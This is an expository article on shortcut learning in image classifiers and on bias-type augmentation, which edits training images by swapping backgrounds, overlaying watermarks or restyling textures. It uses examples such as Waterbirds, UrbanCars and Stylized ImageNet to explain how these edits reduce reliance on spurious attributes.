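# Bias-type augmentation: training image models on controlled synthetic confounds to reduce shortcut learning

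## Shortcut learning and what it means to know the type of a bias

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign one of a fixed set of labels to new ones. For example, it might label birds as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most photographs of gulls and ducks show water, and most photographs of woodpeckers show trees, so the classifier can label these photographs correctly using either the bird's shape or the background. Often it relies on the background, and then it mislabels a gull on a forest path as a landbird. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change.

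One remedy is bias-type augmentation, which means editing or generating training images so that the misleading attribute (here, the background) no longer predicts the label. The user needs to know only what kind of attribute misleads the model.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a dataset called Waterbirds, which is still in use. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto oceans and lakes, and 95% of the landbirds onto forests. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, then a standard image network, averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to the same proportions, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

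### The basic terms

In this example the *core feature*, the property that defines the label, is the shape of the bird. The background is a *spurious attribute* because it correlates with the label in training but does not define it. A *group* consists of all images that share one label and one value of each spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are *bias-aligned*, and the other two groups are *bias-conflicting*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is the 60.0% above. It can reveal failures that average accuracy hides. On images in these proportions, a rule that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it would misclassify every bias-conflicting image.

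*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training images,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction on image xᵢ with label yᵢ. Nothing in that sum separates a bird from a lake. Whether the model ends up using one or the other depends on which is easier to learn and which is more reliable in the data at hand. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give both reasons: training tends towards the simpler rule, and it also favours the spurious attribute when the core feature is the noisier of the two. Timing matters as well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a proof, for a simplified network, that a spurious feature which is frequent enough and stronger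 than the core feature is the faster one to learn early in training.

The 56 waterbirds on land may not correct the rule, because a large network can memorize them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard model that classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, and failed only on new images like the exceptions. Checking its training accuracy group by group would not have revealed the problem.

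Spurious features are harder to define than the bird example suggests. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines them statistically, as features that add information about the target beyond the core feature during training but not during deployment. This definition is precise but too narrow for Waterbirds, where the species fully determines the label. The background adds no information there, yet networks still use it. Steinmann and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if it depends on a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious.

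That definition fits, but it leaves a judgement to a human, and the judgement can be difficult. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) discusses wildlife cameras fixed to one spot. The number of trees in the frame is incidental, but the background also reveals the habitat, and wild African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. When the animal is blurred, the habitat may be the best evidence of its species. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the background are spurious and which are worth keeping.

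### Knowing the type, and knowing the value in every image

Methods for reducing shortcut learning differ in what the user must already know. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into four categories on this basis.

| Category | What the user must know about the shortcut | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard augmentation and regularization | Nothing | Blending two images (Mixup), blanking out a patch (Cutout) |
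| 2. Targeted augmentation | Its type | Restyling textures, swapping backgrounds, overlaying watermarks |
| 3. Methods that use shortcut labels | Its value in each image | Minimizing the loss of the worst group (group DRO), retraining the last layer (DFR) |
| 4. Methods that infer shortcut labels | Nothing; an algorithm estimates the values | Training again with more weight on a first model's errors (JTT) |

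Bias-type augmentation, which Li and colleagues call "targeted augmentation", is the second category. A *bias type* is a single statement about a whole dataset, such as "backgrounds are misleading here". A *group label* is an annotation of one image, such as "this bird has water behind it". Waterbirds has group labels because the people who made it pasted each bird onto a background they had chosen. Ordinary photographs seldom have them. ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph collection long used to train vision models, has no group labels for its shortcuts, so Li and colleagues could not run the methods of category 3 on it, but they could run targeted augmentation.

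An image edit takes the place of the labels. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a typical one for Waterbirds. An image generator repaints everything outside the bird's outline, once for each of four fixed text prompts: a calm ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountainside and a forest floor. Each training bird then appears on water and on land equally often. Nobody has to record the original background, but the method does need an outline of the bird.

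An *exact edit* changes only the intended attribute, which is possible when an image consists of separate parts, such as a bird pasted onto a background. A *generated edit* comes from a generative model, which may miss the attribute or alter the object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) supplies terms for the two resulting weaknesses. *Coverage* is the set of spurious attributes that the available edits randomize, and it is rarely complete in practice. A *validator* is the model or person that checks whether an edited image still fits its label. A *false accept* occurs when the validator passes an image whose core feature has changed.

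Group labels are expensive, but they can improve worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, proposed by Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the largest group loss instead of the average, and with early stopping it reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in 2019. This made category 3 the standard to beat for some years. Alavi has since reported a method without group labels that outperforms every group-label method in the comparison on Waterbirds, provided it can choose from a ready library of exact edits, though it is weaker with generated edits.

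An algorithm that isn't told the bias type cannot identify the shortcut from the training data alone. Alavi cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues showing that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. For example, the same bird photographs can fit a model in which the bird defines the label and the background merely correlates with it, or one in which the roles are reversed. Choosing between them requires a further assumption. A person who names the bias type states that assumption openly, whereas a method of category 4 builds it into the algorithm, for example by assuming that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut.

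The categories in the table are less distinct in experiments. In tests on their own dataset of cars, Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop training, which requires group labels for the validation images. Their type-only methods therefore had some help from group labels. Alavi does not use group labels even for model selection, except with the comparison methods that require them, so the two papers' results are not quite comparable.

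Gao and colleagues use the name "targeted augmentation" more narrowly, for edits that randomize the spurious part of an attribute and preserve the useful part. For the wildlife cameras, they paste an animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species, which randomizes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. A user of their version must know which aspects of the background to preserve, as well as the type of bias.

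### Found, pasted and generated confounds

Spurious attributes enter images in several ways, and what an experimenter can control depends on which one is involved. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and water, from those that arise only in the sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear on every waterbird picture and no others.

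ImageNet contains a correlation that arose from how its images were collected. Li and colleagues discovered that many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. They conjecture that this reflects how such pictures look on the web. No carton photograph in the validation set has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images across all classes. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and several larger ones lost far less accuracy, but none was immune. Even for CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 percentage points.

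Three of the standard datasets rely on confounds that already exist in photographs. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces; Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, and standard training in 2019 gave 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts natural photographs into 12,868 sets by context, such as "cat with sink". Its usual test is cats against dogs, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The photographs are unaltered, but the researchers set the strength of the confound by choosing how many outdoor cats and indoor dogs to include (12%, 6% or 1% of the training images). *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) also uses contexts found in existing photographs, collected by searching the web for phrases like "dog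 sitting on grass" and keeping 232,400 images out of more than a million. It covers 80 categories, each in ten contexts common to all categories and ten of its own.

Compositing gives much tighter control. The simplest example is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Each handwritten digit is labelled by whether it is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. A program then paints each digit red or green, which for present purposes is the same as pasting in a confound. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% at test. A network trained the standard way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below chance, because it had learned the colour.

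Waterbirds images are also pasted composites, and the dataset's creators split each label evenly between backgrounds in the validation and test sets so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. They note that a developer with ordinary data would not have a balanced validation set. Controlling the background also does not guarantee correct labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in which three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds.

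Li and colleagues' car dataset, UrbanCars, adds a second spurious attribute because removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Each image shows a car pasted onto a street or a country road, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow pasted beside it. The label is the car's body type, "urban" for sedans and hatchbacks and "country" for trucks and vans. The background and the object each agree with the label 95% of the time, independently of one another. Label, background and object combine into eight groups, and both attributes disagree with the label in only 0.25% of training images.

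ImageNet-9 tests a correlation between object and background that is already present in photographs, but it does so with composite images. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted objects onto new backgrounds to make the test images. In Mixed-Same, each object sits on a background from another image of its own class, and in Mixed-Rand on a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand is the *background gap*. Since both versions are composites, the effects of cutting and pasting largely cancel out. The gap was 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet models of 2020. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses these images, matching them by object so that only the background differs within a pair.

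*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses entirely generated images. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion produced 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and a captioning model filtered out pictures without a recognizable dog. In the simpler versions, each breed appears on its own background in 97% or 87% of the training images, then on another breed's background at test. Other versions tie pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds and swap the pairs at test.

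Besides the correlations that the researchers chose, a generator introduces others from its own training data. According to *How Bias Binds* (2025), text-to-image models often capture the spurious correlations in their training sets. *DOS* (2025) found that objects with different usual backgrounds seldom appear in the same caption in a dataset of the kind used to train such models, and it attributes part of the models' failures to draw such objects together to this scarcity. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) argue that diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, memorize the correlations among their conditions and distort combinations that were rare in training. Their experiments use synthetic, tabular and text data, so they are only indirect evidence about photographs.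 If the same holds for images, it would make bias-type augmentation harder, because the method needs pictures of rare combinations, such as a waterbird in a forest.

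## Why randomizing an attribute stops a model from using it

Pictures of waterbirds in forests are useful in training because they weaken the link between background and label. If each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, the background carries no information about the label, so relying on it doesn't improve a model's predictions. Bias-type augmentation edits existing photographs instead of taking new ones, and it isn't obvious that this has the same effect.

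### Editing as a simulated experiment

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) gives a condition under which randomizing an attribute stops a model from using it. The paper's example is a collection of photographs of cows and camels. The country where a photographer works affects both the animal and the landscape. In Switzerland, for example, a photographer is more likely to see a cow on a green pasture than a camel or a desert. The country is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. In the paper's causal diagram, the confounder influences the label (the animal) and the setting (the landscape). The label determines core features such as the animal's shape, the setting determines features such as the landscape's colours, and the two kinds of feature together produce the image. A model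 can use sand as a shortcut because sand is evidence about the country, and so about the animal.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes. Someone who moved cows and camels between deserts and pastures at random would be intervening on the landscape, which would then no longer depend on the country. Ilse and colleagues argue that a random edit can simulate this if

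aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where f is the process that produces an image, h_y stands for the core features, h_d for the features that depend on the setting, and do(h_d) for setting those features at random. In words, editing the finished photograph must give the same result as changing the landscape first and then taking the photograph. Cutting out a bird and pasting it onto a random background comes close.

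The equation assumes that the edit changes every feature the setting influences and leaves the core features alone. These are strong assumptions, and Ilse and colleagues concede that users can seldom check either. Their simulation suggests that an imperfect edit can still help. They gave a linear regression five features that depended on the setting and five core features, and used random noise as the augmentation. Adding noise to all five setting features reduced the error to that of a model with only the core features. Adding it to three or more was enough to beat standard training, in some cases even when noise was also added to core features.

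Many common edits change an image without separating the spurious attribute from the core feature. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, illustrate this with handwritten digits in which, for example, most 1s are white on green. Rotating or enlarging such an image still leaves a white 1 on green. CutMix, which assembles images from patches of other images, has the same problem because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour. Reddy and colleagues define a measure of confounding between two attributes and prove that, in their causal diagram, it equals twice the mutual information between them. The measure is therefore zero exactly when the attributes are independent, regardless of how the edited images look.

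Random rotation does help when the angle is itself the spurious attribute. Ilse and colleagues trained a network on digits at three fixed angles, with a different mix of digits at each angle, and tested it on a fourth. Random rotation raised the average accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9%. Applying all ten of their candidate edits at once gave only 70.5%, probably because some combinations destroyed core features. Rotation alone also hurt performance on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. An edit can remove useful evidence even when it preserves the label. For example, rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label, but it removes the upright posture that helps a model recognize the dog.

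Ilse and colleagues chose among the ten edits by training a second classifier to recognize which training environment an image came from, then keeping the edits that reduced its accuracy most. This procedure requires a record of each image's environment and a person who uses knowledge of the bias type to list the candidate edits.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about edits that miss their target. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, they show that if an edit never changes the true outcome, the edited data have exactly the distribution that an intervention on the process behind the images would have produced. They prove that, in a linear model with unlimited data, such edits reduce the error due to confounding if they vary the spurious features, and otherwise leave it no worse than standard training does. The fall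 to 70.5% does not necessarily contradict this result, because the guarantee holds only for edits that leave the true outcome unchanged, and ten simultaneous edits can easily make a small digit unreadable. The theorem also covers only error under intervention, so it does not rule out a fall in accuracy on ordinary data.

### How much weight the background gets

The causal account gives the condition for a clean edit but not the size of the effect. For that, Alavi uses a linear model simple enough to solve by hand. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, with labels +1 and −1. The core feature agrees with the label with probability p, the background agrees with it with probability ρ, and the two are independent once the label is known. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, adds up the features with a weight on each and predicts the label from the sign of the total. With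 unlimited data, a feature that takes the values +1 and −1 and agrees with the label with probability u gets the weight

λ(u) = log(u/(1−u)),

which is its log-odds. (For a feature of size a, the weight is λ(u)/a, so its contribution to the total stays the same.) The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A feature that is right with probability u multiplies the odds of the label it points to by u/(1−u). Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds in turn, so their logarithms add.

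Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 85% of the time, perhaps because some birds are small or half hidden, and the background agrees 95% of the time. Their weights are 1.73 and 2.94. For a waterbird on land with a clearly visible shape, the total is 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, so the model calls it a landbird and gives the correct label a probability of 23%.

Replacing the background with a random one in some or all of the training images makes the background agree with the label less often. A random background agrees with the label half the time, so editing half the images lowers the overall agreement from 95% to ½ × 95% + ½ × 50% = 72.5%.

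| Share of training images edited | Background agrees with label | Weight of background | Total for a clear bird on the wrong background | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.94 | −1.21 | Wrong |
| Half | 72.5% | 0.97 | +0.77 | Right |
| All | 50% | 0 | +1.73 | Right |

The model classifies a bird on a mismatched background correctly if the core feature weighs more than the background. In this example, that happens once the agreement between background and label falls below 85%, which requires editing about 22% of the images. Editing more images changes the model's confidence but not its decisions. Real photographs vary more, so a remaining background weight of 0.97 can still decide the label of a blurred bird, or add to the effect of another shortcut that points the same way.

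Partial editing is easy to do by accident. Augmentation often means adding edited images to the original dataset, as Reddy and colleagues describe it. Adding one edited copy of each photograph leaves half the images unedited, which corresponds to the "half" row of the table. Alavi recommends editing every training image.

The rule fits simulated data closely. Alavi fitted logistic regressions to 100,000 samples with three or five shortcuts and compared their decisions with the rule's in 7,680 cases. The two disagreed in 0.39% of cases, all near-ties. A deep network can't match the rule as exactly, but a ResNet-18 showed the same pattern when Alavi trained it to tell cats from dogs in images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. The measured influence of a shortcut averaged 5.27 if the training edits left it unchanged and 0.10 if they randomized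 it.

### Why a perfect core feature is not enough

Trained networks use the background in Waterbirds, which this formula doesn't explain. By this formula, a core feature that is always right, like the bird's species, has infinite log-odds, so no background could outweigh it.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced the problem in a linear model. One feature in their data always equaled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the other 298 features were random noise. After training on 1,000 samples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not fix this.

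Puli and colleagues trace this to the standard loss. The *margin* of an example is the model's total multiplied by the true label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent moves towards the *max-margin* solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

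The max-margin solution keeps weights small, which favours large features. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut produces as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and it correctly classifies about 900 of the 1,000 samples. The model can fit the 100 or so exceptions by memorizing their noise, which takes only small weights when there are many noise features. With d features, weights that copy the exceptions' noise raise the margins of those exceptions in proportion to d, but change the margins of other samples only in proportion to √d. The shortcut and the memorized noise together can then need smaller weights than the core feature would. Puli and colleagues prove that, for large enough training sets, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise features to memorize them,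 and the shortcut is large enough. The model does not need more parameters than training examples, and in the experiment it had 300 parameters for 1,000 examples.

Alavi also solves the max-margin case, but without noise features. In this case, each feature contributes to the model's output in proportion to the square of its size. If the core feature has size 1, the background has size 2 and both always agree with the label in training, they contribute in the ratio 1 to 4, so the model mislabels a bird on the wrong background. Randomizing the background brings its weight to zero because training then includes birds on both backgrounds. Any weight on the background would raise the margin for birds on one and lower it for birds on the other, reducing the smallest margin, which the solution maximizes.

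In this version, a partly edited dataset works as well as a fully edited one, because a few exceptions are enough to rule out the shortcut. This result can't be relied on in practice, because it holds only when the model has nothing to memorize. The 100 exceptions in the experiment by Puli and colleagues did not prevent the shortcut, and neither did the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Editing every image is safer because it turns about half the training set into exceptions, far more than the tenth that the theorem covers, and a model needs more noise features to memorize more exceptions.

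Puli and colleagues prefer to change the loss instead of the data, using losses that reward equal margins on all examples. In their linear model, with fewer features than samples, equal margins are possible only if all the weight is on the core feature. This approach needs no edits and no knowledge of the bias type, but its justification depends on the core feature determining the label perfectly.

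### Making a shortcut harder to learn

Augmentation can also help when the attribute still predicts the label afterwards. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) explains this with the example of a cow detector that relies on grass. In a black-and-white photograph, grass is mostly fine texture, so blurring it weakens the grass much more than the cow. Grass remains a good predictor of cows, but it contributes less to each training step, and the cow's own features contribute relatively more.

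The relative contributions matter because features compete during training. Once a network classifies an image confidently, that image has little further effect on the weights, so the features the network learns first leave less training signal for the others. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer network that learns common features faster than rare ones. If a core feature is too rare, such as left-facing cows in a collection where most face right, the network memorizes the noise in those images before it learns the feature. They prove that an augmentation that makes all the core features equally common, as mirroring does for the cows, lets the network learn all of them. For spurious features they only sketch an argument, which suggests that the network learns such a feature at a rate that depends on how much more often it appears in one class than in the other.

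The evidence on spurious features is therefore mainly experimental. Shen and colleagues took cat and dog pictures of 32 by 32 pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and added one fixed row of random pixel values to a proportion of them. The row lay in the upper half of cat pictures and the lower half of dog pictures, at positions 9 and 22, 12 and 19, or 15 and 16. They compared three ways of training a ResNet20, a small image network:

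- no augmentation, with every image cropped to its central 28 by 28 pixels;
- a random 28-by-28 crop in each pass through the data, which moves the row and the animal together;
- a random shift of the row alone, by up to two pixels in each pass, followed by the central crop.

They averaged the results over five runs and tested on images without the row.

At positions 15 and 16, the shifted rows in cat and dog pictures largely overlap. As in ordinary randomization, the shift removes most of the information about the class, and test accuracy stayed about the same for almost every proportion of marked images. At positions 9 and 22, the shifted row lies between 7 and 11 in cat pictures and between 20 and 24 in dog pictures, so it identifies the class as reliably as before. Test accuracy still improved, even though no other pixel had changed. Random cropping could improve it further, probably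 because it also varied the position of the animal's own features.

The log-odds model cannot explain this gain, because the shift doesn't change the agreement between row and label. The test images had no row, so the results show that the network learned more about cats and dogs, but not how it would classify a cat whose row was in the lower half. The protection may depend on when training stops, since the network could still learn the shortcut. The theorems cover training only until the network fits all the training images. An attribute that the edits have fully randomized poses no such risk, because it doesn't help predict the label, however long training lasts.

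A separate experiment by Shen and colleagues supports the general idea. They assembled training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in which some were fixed, altered copies of others. When at least half were originals, an altered copy was almost as useful as a new photograph. The network saw at most one altered version of each picture, too few for it to learn to ignore the alteration in general. Instead, moving a feature, such as shifting a cat's ear by two pixels, seems to have helped the network learn that feature.

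### The price in ordinary accuracy

A shortcut helps as long as it holds, so a model that stops using it can lose accuracy on data like the training set. This happened on Colored MNIST, the red and green digits with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When Ilse and colleagues randomized hue and shifted the digits, accuracy on the training environments fell from 87.4% to 72.1%, while accuracy on the test set, where the colours are mostly reversed, rose from 17.1% to 74.1%. Both new figures are close to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone.

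The linear model explains the loss of accuracy. When the core feature, the bird, is right 85% of the time and the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, a model trained on unedited images always follows the background and scores 95% on ordinary data. After full randomization, it follows the bird and scores 85%. Randomizing the background in only half the images lowers accuracy by the same ten points, because the core feature already outweighs the background at that stage. Partial editing therefore doesn't provide robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy, at least in this model. If the core feature were right 97% of the time, its weight of 3.48 would exceed the background's even without editing, and randomization would not reduce accuracy.

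Experiments with deep networks also show that the accuracy lost through randomization depends on the core feature. In the cat-and-dog images with four shortcuts, Alavi found that standard training gave 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0.0% on the worst group. Randomizing all four shortcuts raised the worst group to 70.9%, but the animals alone support only about 73%, so most of the ordinary accuracy above that level had come from the shortcuts. Some groups whose accuracy should have stayed the same under the theory lost 8.5 points on average as the edits covered more shortcuts. These groups included pictures in which the network misread the animal but a shortcut had led it to the correct answer.

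Birds are easier for a pretrained network to classify. On a version of Waterbirds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, standard training reached 98.9% accuracy on ordinary images. With both attributes randomized, even the worst group reached 98.2%, so randomizing lowered accuracy by at most about 0.7 points.

Randomizing less can avoid some of the loss in accuracy, as when Gao and colleagues vary the trees in wildlife photographs but roughly keep the habitat. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on where the model will be used. In the 85% and 95% example, a model that follows the background is right exactly as often as the background agrees with the label. It is more accurate than the model trained on randomized backgrounds as long as that agreement is above 85%. If the backgrounds were reversed, so that only 5% agreed, it would be right 5% of the time, while the model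 trained on randomized backgrounds would still score 85%.

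## Edits without a generative model: overlays, restyled textures and swapped backgrounds

The right edit for randomizing an attribute depends on the bias type. Some edits change the whole picture and need little besides the photograph, while others require separating the object from its surroundings first.

| Bias type | Input | Operation | Output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Photograph | Print random characters over it | Watermarks on images of every class | Watermarks of another style may still mislead the model |
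| Colour | Photograph | Shift the colours at random, or remove them | The same scene in other colours | Object and background change together; colour may be a core feature |
| Texture | Photograph and a collection of paintings | Transfer a painting's style | The same shapes with a painted surface | Lower accuracy on ordinary photographs |
| Background | Photograph, object mask and other backgrounds | Paste the object onto a new background | The same object in another place | A bad mask cuts off part of the object or keeps part of the old background |
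| Co-occurring object | Photograph and masks of both objects | Replace or cover the second object | The same object in different company | Objects without a mask stay in the picture |

### Overlays, colours and textures

Li and colleagues printed random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters over ImageNet training photographs to reduce a model's reliance on the watermark found in carton images. They varied the characters' number, size and position, then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the edited and original images together. Adding a test watermark to every validation image lowered accuracy by 25.4 points before the augmentation and by 5.8 points after it. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed. The watermark still raised accuracy on cartons by 14 points, down from 30. Part of the shortcut may have survived because the original watermarked carton photographs stayed in the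 training set and the earlier layers were fixed.

The random characters matter because the shortcut is fairly specific. An ordinary ResNet-50 dropped 26.6 points with the dense Chinese characters of the test watermark, but 6.1 with the simpler characters for the numbers one to six and 2.7 with a Japanese word. Someone who knows that watermarks mislead the model must still guess how much the watermarks vary.

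Colour jitter, a random change of hue, brightness and saturation, is part of many ordinary training recipes. Randomizing hue worked on the red and green digits of Colored MNIST because colour was the whole spurious attribute. In a photograph of a bird on a lake, the same shift recolours both, and the lake is still recognizable by its waves. Removing colour often does little harm to the core feature. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that networks recognized greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones. Their test used 16 broad categories, such as cat and truck, but colour would be a core feature for telling lemons from limes.

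General-purpose edits can make a background shortcut worse. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) added colour jitter, Mixup and CutMix to standard training on a version of Waterbirds without bias-conflicting images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the edits made the network rely more on backgrounds, but they did not test the three separately.

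Stylized ImageNet is an early example of an edit aimed at one bias type. Geirhos and colleagues made test images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of a ResNet-50's. The researchers then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434. They used AdaIN, a fast style-transfer network that largely keeps the shapes in a picture but replaces its local texture. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images matched the shape 81% of the time. To check that the texture cues had gone, they trained networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These networks had the correct label among their top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 10.0% of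 stylized ones.

Texture is also useful evidence, so training on stylized images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds gave 74.6%, and further training on the originals raised this to 76.7%. The network trained on stylized images was more robust to most distortions but less robust to blur, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges. Li and colleagues later retrained only the last layer on stylized and original images. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between photographs and drawings, toys and other renditions only slightly, from 56.2 to 53.2 points, and slightly increased reliance on the watermark.

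### Cutting and pasting with a mask

Changing only the background requires a *mask*, an array with one number for each pixel: 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The edited image is

edited image = mask × foreground + (1 − mask) × new background,

calculated pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pixel comes from the original photograph, and where it is 0, from the new background. Values in between blend the two along the edge.

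The new background should not contain an object of its own. Li and colleagues removed the old object by covering it with copies of the picture's largest rectangle containing only background, then pasted in an object from another class. Retraining only the last layer on these images reduced the background gap on ImageNet-9 from 5.2 to 4.7 points.

In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing the original object from a background before pasting in a new one. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on pasted ImageNet objects. It reached 43.0% accuracy when the backgrounds were unaltered photographs and 68.7% when an inpainting model, which fills holes in pictures, had removed the original objects. If those objects remain, the network trains on partly wrong labels, such as "dog" for a dog pasted beside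 a cat.

A mask that is too small cuts off part of the object, such as a beak or a leg, and one that is too large includes a strip of the old background. In both papers that tested this, masks that were too small did more harm. Roder and Schweighofer divided Waterbirds images into a grid of cells and trained a network to find the ones that contained the bird. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply when the training labels included only cells completely inside the bird, but only slightly when they included every cell that touched it. Nauen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they shrank or expanded masks on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The Waterbirds result is more informative about shortcuts, because average accuracy could stay the same, or even rise, while the model kept using a strip of old background.

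Even an accurate mask can leave a trace of the old background around the object. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a duck is half duck and half lake, and the mask there is ½. After pasting onto a forest, the pixel becomes

½ × (½ duck + ½ lake) + ½ forest = ¼ duck + ¼ lake + ½ forest.

If the mask includes a thin rim of lake around the duck, that rim is pasted onto every new background and still correlates with the label. Blurring the mask hides the hard line around the object but doesn't remove the lake's colour. In experiments by Nauen and colleagues, blurring raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on ImageNet and did not improve it on Tiny ImageNet.

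Lighting can leave a similar trace. A duck photographed on bright water may have light reflected onto its underside, and that light remains when the background is swapped for a forest. Neither paper measured the effect of lighting separately.

Such traces act as a shortcut only if they predict the label. If only the waterbird images are composites, a visible outline identifies a waterbird. The outline doesn't predict the class when every image is a composite, but a leftover rim of lake or a reflection from water still can. A model may also learn to find objects by these pasted outlines, which doesn't help with natural photographs.

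This approach also works when the misleading cue is an object beside the main one. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues cut out the car and its companion object, such as a cow, then pasted the car back with a companion from the other class. When they also swapped backgrounds and used a separate output layer for each kind of edit, a mismatched companion lowered accuracy by 2.7 points instead of 11.2.

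Edits can also remove the companion instead of replacing it. A 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg trains on some pictures with everything around the main object replaced and others with the object itself covered. The loss rewards the correct label for the first kind and penalizes it for the second. When Li and colleagues tested the method, using noise to replace the car's surroundings and grey to cover the car, a mismatched companion no longer lowered accuracy, but the model relied slightly more on the background.

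### AutoBackSwap: swapping backgrounds with a few hundred labelled images

Waterbirds and UrbanCars come with masks, but most photograph collections don't. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap learns from a small labelled sample to produce rough masks. For Waterbirds, one person marked the bird in 287 training images on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, which took a little over four hours. A small network, EfficientNet-B0, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to the bird, and then did this for the entire training set.

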